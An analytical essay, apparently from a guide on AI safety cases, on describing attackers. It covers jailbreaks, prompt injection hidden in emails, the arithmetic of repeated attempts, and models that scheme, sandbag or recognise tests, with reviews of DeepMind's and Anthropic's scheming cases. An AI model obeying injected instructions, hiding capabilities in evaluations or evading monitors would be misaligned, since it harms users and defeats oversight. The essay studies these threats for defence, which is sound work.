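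Time, money and skill can partly replace one another. Anthropic works with firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, which suggests that an unskilled attacker could get one from somebody else. An author who describes attackers as unskilled should also say whether they can buy or copy the work of skilled people.

### Attackers who never log in

The law firm's attacker does not need an account on the assistant. They can use hidden text in an ordinary email, such as white text on a white background, to instruct the assistant to remove a label and send the file. The assistant has to read the email to answer it. Because the model receives the firm's instructions and the email together as text, it may treat the hidden instruction as an order from the firm. Hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, to change what it does, is called prompt injection.

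Identity checks and account bans work against users who attempt jailbreaks, but they do little to stop prompt injection, because there the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker. The entry on actions has to list every place where an outsider could put text or images that the model will read, including web pages, shared documents and calendar invitations. Some system designs limit what injected instructions can achieve, but the author still needs the list to show that the design covers every place on it.

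*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a good example of how to describe an attacker. Its attackers target web agents, which browse the internet for a user, by showing them pop-ups and pages with instructions that conceal a malicious aim. One version of the attacker knows nothing about the defence and always uses the same default pages. The adaptive version may query the defended agent for up to 10 rounds and revise the pages each time, using the agent's responses and, for some defences, the defence's own explanations. A developer who cites these results in a safety case also assumes the 10-round limit, and should explain why real attackers would stop there.

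The benchmark also includes attackers who perfect their pages against a different agent and then use them on the target without querying it first. An attacker could easily do this to the law firm by paying for access to the same model, building a rough copy of the assistant and practising on it for weeks. The firm's logs would contain only the final email, so the firm couldn't learn from them how many attempts went into it.

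### Two public catalogues

A safety case can take its categories of attack from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a standard vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to Cisco, which co-wrote the current edition, the previous one grouped attacks under three objectives: making a system unavailable, corrupting its results, and extracting private information. For generative AI, the current edition adds misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around restrictions on what the model may be used for. The hidden instruction in the email corrupts what the assistant does in order to extract private information, so a full description of the attack needs both of those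 labels.

NIST's taxonomy gives headings for describing attackers, such as what they know, but the safety case's author has to fill them in. For the law firm, only someone who understands its cases and opponents can say who would want the files, how much they would spend and how often they would try.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue organised by what attackers do. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe it as a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and mitigations for attacks on AI. A tactic is an attacker's immediate purpose, and a technique is a way to achieve it. One tactic in version 2026.07 is gaining some level of access to a model (MITRE ATLAS, 2026). The September 2025 release contained 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). In that release, MITRE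 also began grading the evidence behind each technique. The grade "feasible", for example, means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

The grades help an author decide what to take seriously, but they aren't probabilities. A technique that has worked only in a laboratory may be easy to use against the law firm, and one that criminals use every week may be irrelevant because the firm lacks the component it targets. The author therefore has to say which techniques the case covers and why. The catalogue also changes as attackers find new methods. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and looked for the techniques attackers most depend on. Anthropic's security standard gives MITRE's older and broader catalogue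 of cyberattacks, ATT&CK, as its example for threat modelling. ATT&CK's October 2026 release added techniques that target or use AI (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026), so a claim to have checked defences against ATT&CK means little without a version number.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is

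$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and attackers make 10,000 attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With the same safeguard, it would be 1% for 100 attempts and 95% for 30,000. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a similar example with a success chance of 1 in 100, where the probability rises from 1% for a single attempt to about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. A success rate is therefore not enough to describe a risk without the expected number of attempts.

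If one success by anybody causes the harm, *n* has to include everyone's attempts. Under this formula, a thousand people who try ten times each are as dangerous as one person who tries 10,000 times. Limiting attempts per account therefore helps only if the number of accounts is limited too.

The same formula gives the amount of testing a claim needs. To rule out a success rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a red team needs about 30,000 independent attempts with no successes. Attackers with 10,000 attempts could still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a success rate of about one in a million, which would take about three million failed attempts to support. Few red teams can do that by hand. Automated testing makes such numbers possible, but scoring errors also accumulate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that if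 an automatic grader wrongly reports success with probability *f* on each response, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *K* responses is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴷ. A long test can therefore make a sound safeguard look broken. A grader that misses real successes has the opposite effect, and the developer has less reason to notice it.

An average success rate can also mislead, because some requests are much easier to get through than others. Suppose that half of a set of harmful requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 1%, so the formula would predict that about 98% of the requests will succeed within 400 attempts each, but the true figure is about 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports this effect in real data. With repeated attempts, the failure rate on any single jailbreaking prompt fell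 exponentially, but the average failure rate over many prompts usually fell much more slowly. An attacker who can choose between requests will choose the easy ones, so the safety case should report the success rate for the easiest useful requests as well as the average.

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that attackers learn nothing from their failures. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that attempt *i* succeeds, given that all the previous ones failed. Then

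$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

If an attacker's first attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and the attacker learns enough from each failure to add another 1 in 10,000, the second attempt has a 2 in 10,000 chance, the third 3 in 10,000, and so on. This attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within about 140 attempts, instead of the 10,000 it would take if the chance stayed the same. The steady rate of improvement is only an illustration, and nobody knows how fast real attackers improve, but the estimate is very sensitive to that rate.

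*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* reports that researchers who adapted their attacks to each defence have broken defences that withstood fixed attacks, including 12 in one set of tests and all eight in another. A success rate measured with a fixed list of prompts should therefore not go into the formula unless the safety case's author can explain why attackers would keep to such a list.

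### A worked example with a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use a description of attackers to estimate risk. The paper's hypothetical developer offers an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could meaningfully help people cause some large-scale harm. The developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, so it claims that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise the expected harm above a chosen threshold.

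The safety case describes the attackers as novices, who work alone with less than $30,000 and little or no experience in the relevant field. An "attempt" is a whole project on which a novice spends more than two weeks, rather than a single prompt. The case also claims that the assistant could push the risk over the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route. The evidence for this is the judgement of experts who have seen tests of the model's capabilities. Every later step in the argument concerns novices on that route, so none would reveal whether the assistant also gave significant help to trained specialists.

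To measure the safeguards, threat-model experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route. Red-team members then try to get the protected assistant to fulfil them. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give, and records how many requests each tester has got the assistant to fulfil after a given amount of time. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them, rather than interrupting the test with a real ban, and adds to their time the delay in getting a new account, which a separate team has measured. The resulting curve shows how much effort it takes to get a given number of requests fulfilled.

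The testers' effort can stand in for the attackers' effort only if the testers are at least as good at evading safeguards and try as hard. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer hire skilled contractors, pay them bonuses for success and make sure they own no shares in the company. Testers can enter any input, attempt the requests in any order, search the internet and buy jailbreaks. They also get at least as much information about the safeguards as attackers will have. If the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards at release, the testers need that description during the test.

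The case claims only that testers are more competent on average than novices. With thousands of novices and a few dozen testers, the best novice may be better than any tester, and the others can copy what that person finds. Clymer and colleagues address this by continuing the red-teaming after release and having testers look for jailbreaks that have begun to circulate. This seems right, although it assumes testers find a shared jailbreak about as soon as attackers do.

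The developer next estimates the expected yearly damage *R*:

$$R = a D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt.$$

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage if one succeeds. The function *p*(*t*) is the probability that a novice who invests time *t* succeeds, and *f_T*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to invest. The integral is the average chance of success over all novices. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

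The red team's result enters through the success curve. If a novice makes *Q* requests per day, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days with the unprotected assistant. Safeguards add the evasion time *E*(*r*), so the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 20 novices a year make an attempt, that each needs 30 requests at one a day, and that anyone who completes them has a 10% chance of success. If half of the novices are willing to spend 30 days, the assistant without safeguards leads to 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 success a year. The red team finds that the safeguards add 60 days. If only one novice in 20 would spend 90 days, the expected number of successes drops to 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year. If there would have been 0.02 successes a year without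 the assistant, the assistant adds 0.08.

Now suppose somebody posts a jailbreak that cuts the extra time to 10 days, and that 40% of novices would spend 40 days. The expected number of successes rises to 0.8 a year, of which the assistant adds 0.78, almost ten times as much as before. The estimate depends on both how long evasion takes and how quickly novices give up. Red-teaming measures only the evasion time, so experts have to estimate how long people who want to cause a catastrophe are prepared to work on it.

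Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and admit that some are false, but they argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. One assumption is that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. A novice who adapts would drop the requests the assistant refuses and look for a way around them. Another assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. This leaves out people who would never have started without the assistant, unless the developer raises *a* to include them.

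They also assume that attempts are independent. *R* becomes wrong when one novice's jailbreak spreads and raises everyone else's chance of success, because the developer measured *p*(*t*) before that happened. Correlation alone would not make *R* wrong, because expected damages can be added up whether or not attempts are independent.

The developer promises to correct the deployment within one month of a warning that risk will exceed the threshold, restricting access to the assistant if necessary. Clymer and colleagues test that promise with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example settings, one month is fast enough, because novices take so long to complete an attempt that the yearly risk doesn't cross the threshold for three months. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak changes neither the number of attempts nor their timing.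 That is doubtful, because news of a working jailbreak could well attract people who would otherwise not have tried.

A one-month response would not help the law firm, because its attacker needs only one successful email to take the file within seconds. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not suit harms that happen quickly or require few requests. They also call their risk model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The case also includes the claim that the AI model behaves in tests as it does in use, which matters most when the AI model itself may be the adversary. For human attackers, the case depends mostly on expert opinion about who the attackers are, whether the requests are representative and how long novices persist. It is still better than just stating that red-teaming went well, because a reviewer who thinks novices are more persistent can change that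 number and see how the risk estimate changes.

### Who is in scope?

A developer also has to say which attackers it does not claim to stop. RAND, a research organisation, proposed a five-level scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level of "operational capacity", or OC, describes the resources behind a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
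|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; this level also includes insiders with fewer resources but real access |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state |
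| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of published work | Several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

RAND knew that attackers differ in more than one way, but it chose a single scale so that organisations could compare them roughly. Each level includes all the abilities of the levels below. The scale sets out what security an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect something against attackers at a given level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes this clear when it applies the scale to a developer's technical know-how. The organisation has to choose the level itself.

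The levels also leave out the number of operations. RAND's experts rated how likely a single operation is to succeed with each method, and RAND notes that the overall chance is higher with many operations. It estimates that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a developer faced 100 independent operations, each with a 2% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded. A developer that claims security against OC4 in a safety case should therefore state how many such operations it expects.

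RAND designed its OC scale for the theft of model weights and excluded prompt injection unless the attack causes a computer to run code. The scale is also a poor fit for misuse through ordinary access. For example, "OC2" would misstate both the budget and the security knowledge of the novice in Clymer and colleagues' case. This novice may have up to $30,000, which is more than OC2, but may know less about security than the amateur at OC1.

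Anthropic's 2025 report describes one set of attackers for theft and another for misuse. For theft of the weights, it covers politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources. It covers employees, except those who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. This looks like protection up to OC3, except that RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team, who might well have that access. Describing the system as "secure against OC3" could therefore claim more protection than Anthropic does.

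Anthropic excludes the strongest state programmes on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is an assumption about what those states would do with stolen weights, and it doesn't show that Anthropic could prevent the theft. It may be true of a state that already has weapons laboratories, but that state could pass the weights on, or lose them, to someone who might benefit far more. The safety case needs a separate assumption that this will not happen.

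The misuse threat model covers individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers that block harmful answers were narrower than this threat model at launch, because they covered only biological weapons. In its companion report on deployment safeguards, Anthropic says it is most worried about jailbreaks that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. In a later Risk Report, Anthropic separately assesses the threat from jailbreaks of this type that have become public. The estimate in the example above stopped holding when such a jailbreak became public.

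OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes attackers mainly through what the model could do for them. In its middle tier for chemical and biological risks, a model gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. In the highest tier, it can help experts develop a dangerous new threat. The middle tier for cyberattacks refers to small organisations. These definitions set out when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but not how much time, money or persistence the safeguards should withstand. The framework also has no list of attackers who are out of scope. However, OpenAI says that when it accepts a risk, it records foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. A description of the expected attackers would fit well in that record.

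Evidence about actual attackers can show that a safety case's scope is too narrow. Over six months in 2026, Anthropic (2026) found suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and politically motivated individuals using its Claude models in cyber operations. A safety case about cyberattacks that considered only novices would have missed several of them. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors no longer differed from low-risk ones in technical skill but in orchestration, which is roughly how well they coordinated models and tools across a whole operation. If that is right, definitions based on skill, including Clymer and colleagues' novice, may already need revising for cyberattacks. Such evidence is a weak reason to narrow the scope, though, because it covers only people whom Anthropic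 caught. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Do published threat models help attackers?

Anthropic did not publish the details of the misuse threats it had prioritised, because it did not want to make attempts more likely. This concern is a serious objection to everything proposed above, because a good threat model identifies the steps where an attacker most needs help and where the defences are weakest, and a novice may not know either.

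The objection that publishing attack methods helps attackers is weak for theft. RAND published 38 ways to steal model weights and reported that attackers had already used the vast majority of them in the real world. A professional thief would learn little from the list, while a developer might discover a gap. The objection is stronger for biological weapons, because the people in scope are those who lack the knowledge.

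A safety case can give most of its description of attackers without revealing how to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues state their novice attacker's budget, experience and minimum effort but call the harmful route "pathway Y", so the description doesn't tell a novice how to make a weapon. The developer can publish who the attackers are, what access they have and how many attempts it expects, and show the pathway and the harmful requests only to trusted reviewers. The drawback is that outsiders have to rely on those reviewers for the part they can't see. Anthropic reduced this drawback a little by publishing what it was unsure about: how long an attacker would need access to the model, how many potential attackers there are, and whether the route to a weapon might become simpler or more complex.

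## What changes when the AI system itself may be the adversary?

In a misuse case the adversaries are people, and the developer relies on the AI model to help resist them. Some safety cases can't rely on the model, because developers have no dependable way to check what goals it acquired in training. They may have to allow for scheming, where the model covertly pursues goals they did not intend. If the law firm's email assistant were scheming, it could send out a confidential file without any outsider asking for it.

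In the notation for formal proofs, human attackers belong to the environment *E*, but a scheming model is part of the system *S*. The model already has access that an outsider would have to obtain, which at the law firm means every incoming email and client file. No step of the safety case can therefore use the model's good behaviour as a premise.

The model may also know a lot about the safeguards. Models train on public text, which can include research on monitoring and published safety cases. Developers use models to write software, so a model may have worked on the code that will later monitor it or its successors.

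Testing also changes. Red-team members stand in for human attackers, but a scheming model is tested directly. If it recognises the test (evaluation awareness), it can behave well until the test is over. In a test of dangerous abilities, it might instead do badly on purpose (sandbagging).

### What the case has to state about the model

The law firm's description of outside attackers covered their knowledge, observations, actions and resources. The table shows what the firm might write about its own assistant.

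| Part | Entry for the assistant | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Its instructions mention a filter that looks for labels, and it may have read about similar filters in training | A lawyer pastes the firm's security policy into the instructions |
| Memory | It keeps nothing from one email to the next | The supplier switches on a memory feature |
| Tools | It can search the document store and draft replies with attachments, but cannot browse the web or run code | The firm connects it to the billing system |
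| Permissions | It can read every client file and edit the file's properties, including the label, but cannot change the filter | An administrator widens its access to fix a fault |
| View of monitoring | It learns when the filter blocks a reply, but cannot read the filter's log | Someone saves the log in the document store |

The entry on permissions invalidates the firm's safety case, because the filter only looks for labels and the assistant can remove them. This did not matter much while the firm assumed that the assistant would remove a label only if an outsider tricked it. To guard against a scheming assistant, the firm has to withdraw the permission or add a check that the assistant can't influence.

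Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, wrote a description of this kind for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that share a workspace with people. The agent is assumed to write code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, to have read all the existing code and the review process, and to be able to spread an attack over any number of separate changes during the three months covered by the claim. However, it can't write to the environment where automatic checks run, or to the record that links each change to an approved requirement. RobotCorp can test those two limits directly. The assumptions about skill are conservative, because a less capable agent would be easier to catch.

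The claim applies to one combination of model version, permissions and scaffold (the software that feeds prompts to a model and carries out its actions). If any of these changes, the agent may only propose code until RobotCorp repeats its checks. The paper does not settle what share of deliberately planted harmful changes the checks must catch, and most of the evidence has yet to be gathered. The example is therefore useful for its wording but does not show that such safeguards work.

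Barrett and colleagues don't describe the agent's aims beyond assuming that it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what the company intends. They compared their case with British guidance on disloyal employees, which treats capability, opportunity and motivation as the precursors of harmful behaviour, and found that theirs contained little about motivation. Assuming misalignment is reasonable for a worst-case argument, but it means that evidence that the model behaves well can't strengthen the case.

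### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al.). DeepMind made an inability argument, which means it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming, so it did not have to establish what the model's goals were.

The top claim is that a given model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". DeepMind based this on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running. Let *H* mean that the model causes severe harm, *T* that it has the stealth of the most skilled humans, and *W* that it has at least basic situational awareness. The argument is then

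$$H \Rightarrow (T \wedge W), \qquad \neg T \vee \neg W, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

The argument is that severe harm would require both abilities and the model lacks at least one of them, so it can't cause severe harm. This reasoning is valid. It also has some redundancy, because the conclusion still holds if the tests are wrong about one ability but right about the other. That redundancy disappears if severe harm doesn't require both abilities.

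DeepMind worked out the required level of stealth by comparing AI systems with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to do the same.

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to show that the model lacked these abilities. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes both sets. In a stealth test, the model has to achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion. For example, it handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking company rules, if an overseer doesn't catch it. Many of the situational awareness tests check whether the model notices and changes something in its own setup that is holding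 it back. For example, it may have to switch off a filter for swear words before it can write an angry email.

Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro software to help it reason and plan, and ran 50 trials. The model failed every trial in eight of the eleven situational awareness tests. Its best result was 42%, in a test where it had to give itself access to disabled tools. It did poorly in three of the five stealth tests, but its results in the other two, about 44% and 35%, were similar to human performance. Google concluded that the model was below the company's threshold for these abilities, the point where Google could no longer rule out, without extra safeguards, that a model might significantly undermine human control.

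The tests used a preview version labelled 03-25, but Google applied its conclusion to versions up to 06-17. Google therefore assumed that the updates in between had not added the missing abilities. That may well have been true, but the law firm made the same kind of assumption when it relied on the model staying unchanged.

### What the outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026) reports a review by six people from outside DeepMind, each working about one day a week for three months. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter the bias of people who write a safety case for their own product.

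The reviewers praised DeepMind's clear argument, its thoughtful tests and its decision to release them. They also thought DeepMind discussed the possible defeaters of its own case more openly than is usual in public justifications for releasing a frontier model. They attributed the gaps they found to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

The reviewers' first difficulty was working out what system the case covered, because DeepMind had not specified whether "AI model" meant the model alone or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. They had to draw up their own description, which had eleven components, including the people who assign tasks and review the results. In their view, DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model itself.

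The environment was just as unclear. DeepMind claimed the model was safe for "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or throughout Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. DeepMind had not listed which teams would use the model, for which tasks, or under what oversight. It had not defined severe harm either, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

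These omissions affect the argument because a model's environment can supply abilities the model lacks. The law firm's assistant does not need situational awareness to discover the filter if its instructions mention the filter. An assistant with memory could also collect details over many sessions, which a single-session test would miss. A model may not need stealth if its scaffold lets it chain together many small actions that each look innocent. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had not shown that severe harm requires both situational awareness and stealth.

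They also looked for cases where people had caused severe harm despite ordinary oversight. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the company's ordinary controls let through a single bad change, without any need for concealment.

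Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so it doesn't quite refute DeepMind's premise as they defined it, but CrowdStrike's does. Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerned scheming, but that difference hardly helps DeepMind. Its top claim isn't limited to scheming, and if a careless engineer can get a disastrous change through the controls by accident, a scheming model that looks for such a change should need less than the best human stealth.

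DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" for its premise about human oversight, but the reviewers found neither in the paper and described the support as an intuitive analogy. An AI system can act faster than employees and produce more than people can check, and many copies can make the same mistake. These differences weaken the analogy.

### How much the test results prove

The reviewers weighed each result by asking whether it would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model without situational awareness fails a test 99% of the time, and a model that has it and tries its best fails 20% of the time. A failure is then about five times as likely from the first model. But if the second model is sandbagging and also fails 99% of the time, a failure favors neither explanation. The reviewers published only verbal grades,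 because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the tests too closely related.

The table combines Google's results for the five stealth tests with the reviewers' comments.

| Stealth test | Success rate | What the reviewers thought it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Low | Useful evidence of inability, because the model has to find an opportunity, remove the traces and avoid detection |
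| Classifier evasion | Low | Useful evidence, because the model faces an active monitor |
| Strategic rule-breaking | Low | Less, because poor planning could also explain the failures |
| Oversight pattern | About 35% | Weak evidence against DeepMind's claim |
| Decision sabotage | About 44% | Weak evidence against the claim, though the test partly measures persuasion |

In nine of the eleven situational awareness tests, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without editing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. For both abilities, they found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did badly on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim DeepMind needed, that the model lacks the ability in real use.

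The reviewers also called the argument circular, because a model aware enough to recognise the tests could hide that awareness. DeepMind had offered no method for ruling out sandbagging. I don't think deliberate failure is the most likely explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, since Google reported that the model often could not reason through its situation or find a credible strategy. The objection is stronger for more capable models, and DeepMind meant the case to cover immediate successors for four months. Developers are also trying to add situational awareness and planning, because they make a product more useful.

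DeepMind's recorded response is limited. Mary Phuong clarified the intended top claim before the review began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The original paper had listed many of the same defeaters, including sandbagging, noisy human baselines and the possibility that oversight is weaker for AI than for people. DeepMind acknowledged their importance but maintained that the case would hold for the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not estimated the remaining risk or explained why that risk was acceptable.

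They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. If it was only research, it is a little unfair to criticise it for lacking the hazard records a safety engineer would keep, but the objections to its premises apply either way.

### An inability argument that depends on oversight

In the August paper about RobotCorp, Barrett and colleagues tried to use DeepMind's safety case as a ready-made component of RobotCorp's, as a manufacturer might use the safety documents for a bought-in part. They couldn't, partly because DeepMind had assumed that its own oversight would be present. They argue that the supposed inability case was in fact a control case, which relies on safeguards around the model to prevent harm.

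The notation for assume-guarantee reasoning makes this clear. Let *O* be the assumption that oversight of the model is at least as effective as ordinary oversight of employees, and *M* the model. DeepMind's conclusion has the form

$$\langle O \rangle\; M\; \langle \neg H \rangle.$$

A pure inability argument would not need *O*. RobotCorp can buy *M*, but "a customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". Even inside DeepMind, a manager could make *O* false by reducing code review to save time. The model would not have changed, so nobody would have a reason to repeat the tests.

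I think "mixed case" is more accurate than "control case", because most of DeepMind's evidence was about the model's abilities. Still, the assumption raised in the criticism belonged in the top claim. DeepMind could have claimed that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming as long as specified people review its work in a specified way. A reviewer could then have checked whether that oversight existed.

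Barrett and colleagues doubt that inability arguments will remain usable for the most capable models. They point to the stealth and situational awareness of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. An argument that a model is safe because it is aligned would help customers more, since it would hold in any deployment, but Barrett and colleagues know of no published safety case that makes this argument.

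### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has combined several types of argument. In its first report of this kind, a pilot in summer 2025, it concluded that the "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It meant this conclusion to apply also to future models within a stated scope. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report.

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes eight main claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. One, which resembles DeepMind's argument, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. To support this, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and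 an alignment assessment that tests how they behave. It also claims that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts.

However, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if the model is pervasively misaligned and nobody has noticed. The safety case therefore has to rely mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely or on the model being unable to act on it. Much of the evidence for both claims comes from tests.

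Several lines of argument give less protection if one false assumption can undermine them together. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that catastrophe requires strong covert capabilities (10% likely), unnoticed pervasive misalignment (2%) and failed safeguards (40%). If these are independent, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.08%. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that the model recognises the tests, and that in this case the first two figures should be 50% and 10%. The overall probability becomes

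$$0.9 \times 0.0008 + 0.1 \times (0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.4) = 0.00272,$$

or about 0.27%, more than three times as high. Anthropic lists both relevant doubts among the report's limitations: the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and evaluation awareness may be more common.

Anthropic also makes the adequacy of its threat modelling a separate claim that it must argue for in the report, which is better practice than assuming it. But the report includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, the model family under suspicion. This review might find real errors, but its approval should carry little weight. Barrett and colleagues recommend that whenever a system can take part in its own assurance, the safety case should address how far its contributions count as evidence.

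An earlier report, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), assessed the company's model Claude Mythos Preview in April. Three days after the date on the report, Anthropic amended it to make clear that red-teaming had covered one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system. Readers who thought the first version meant the whole system would have had too much confidence in the untested parts.

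Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while questioning how it reached them. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed most with the alignment assessment, because it thought the model's evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

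Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises METR's verdict as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that risk is low.

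METR had much more access when it reviewed another section of the same report, on automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A safety case that cites an outside review should therefore state what the reviewers could see, because reviewers can agree after quite different amounts of checking.

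### When a model can recognise a test

Almost every argument about scheming assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. A simple calculation shows how evaluation awareness undermines this. Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability *q* on tasks it takes to be real, and never on tasks it takes to be tests. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, and mistakes a share *s* of real tasks for tests, then

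$$\text{rate in tests} = (1-r)\,q, \qquad \text{rate in use} = (1-s)\,q.$$

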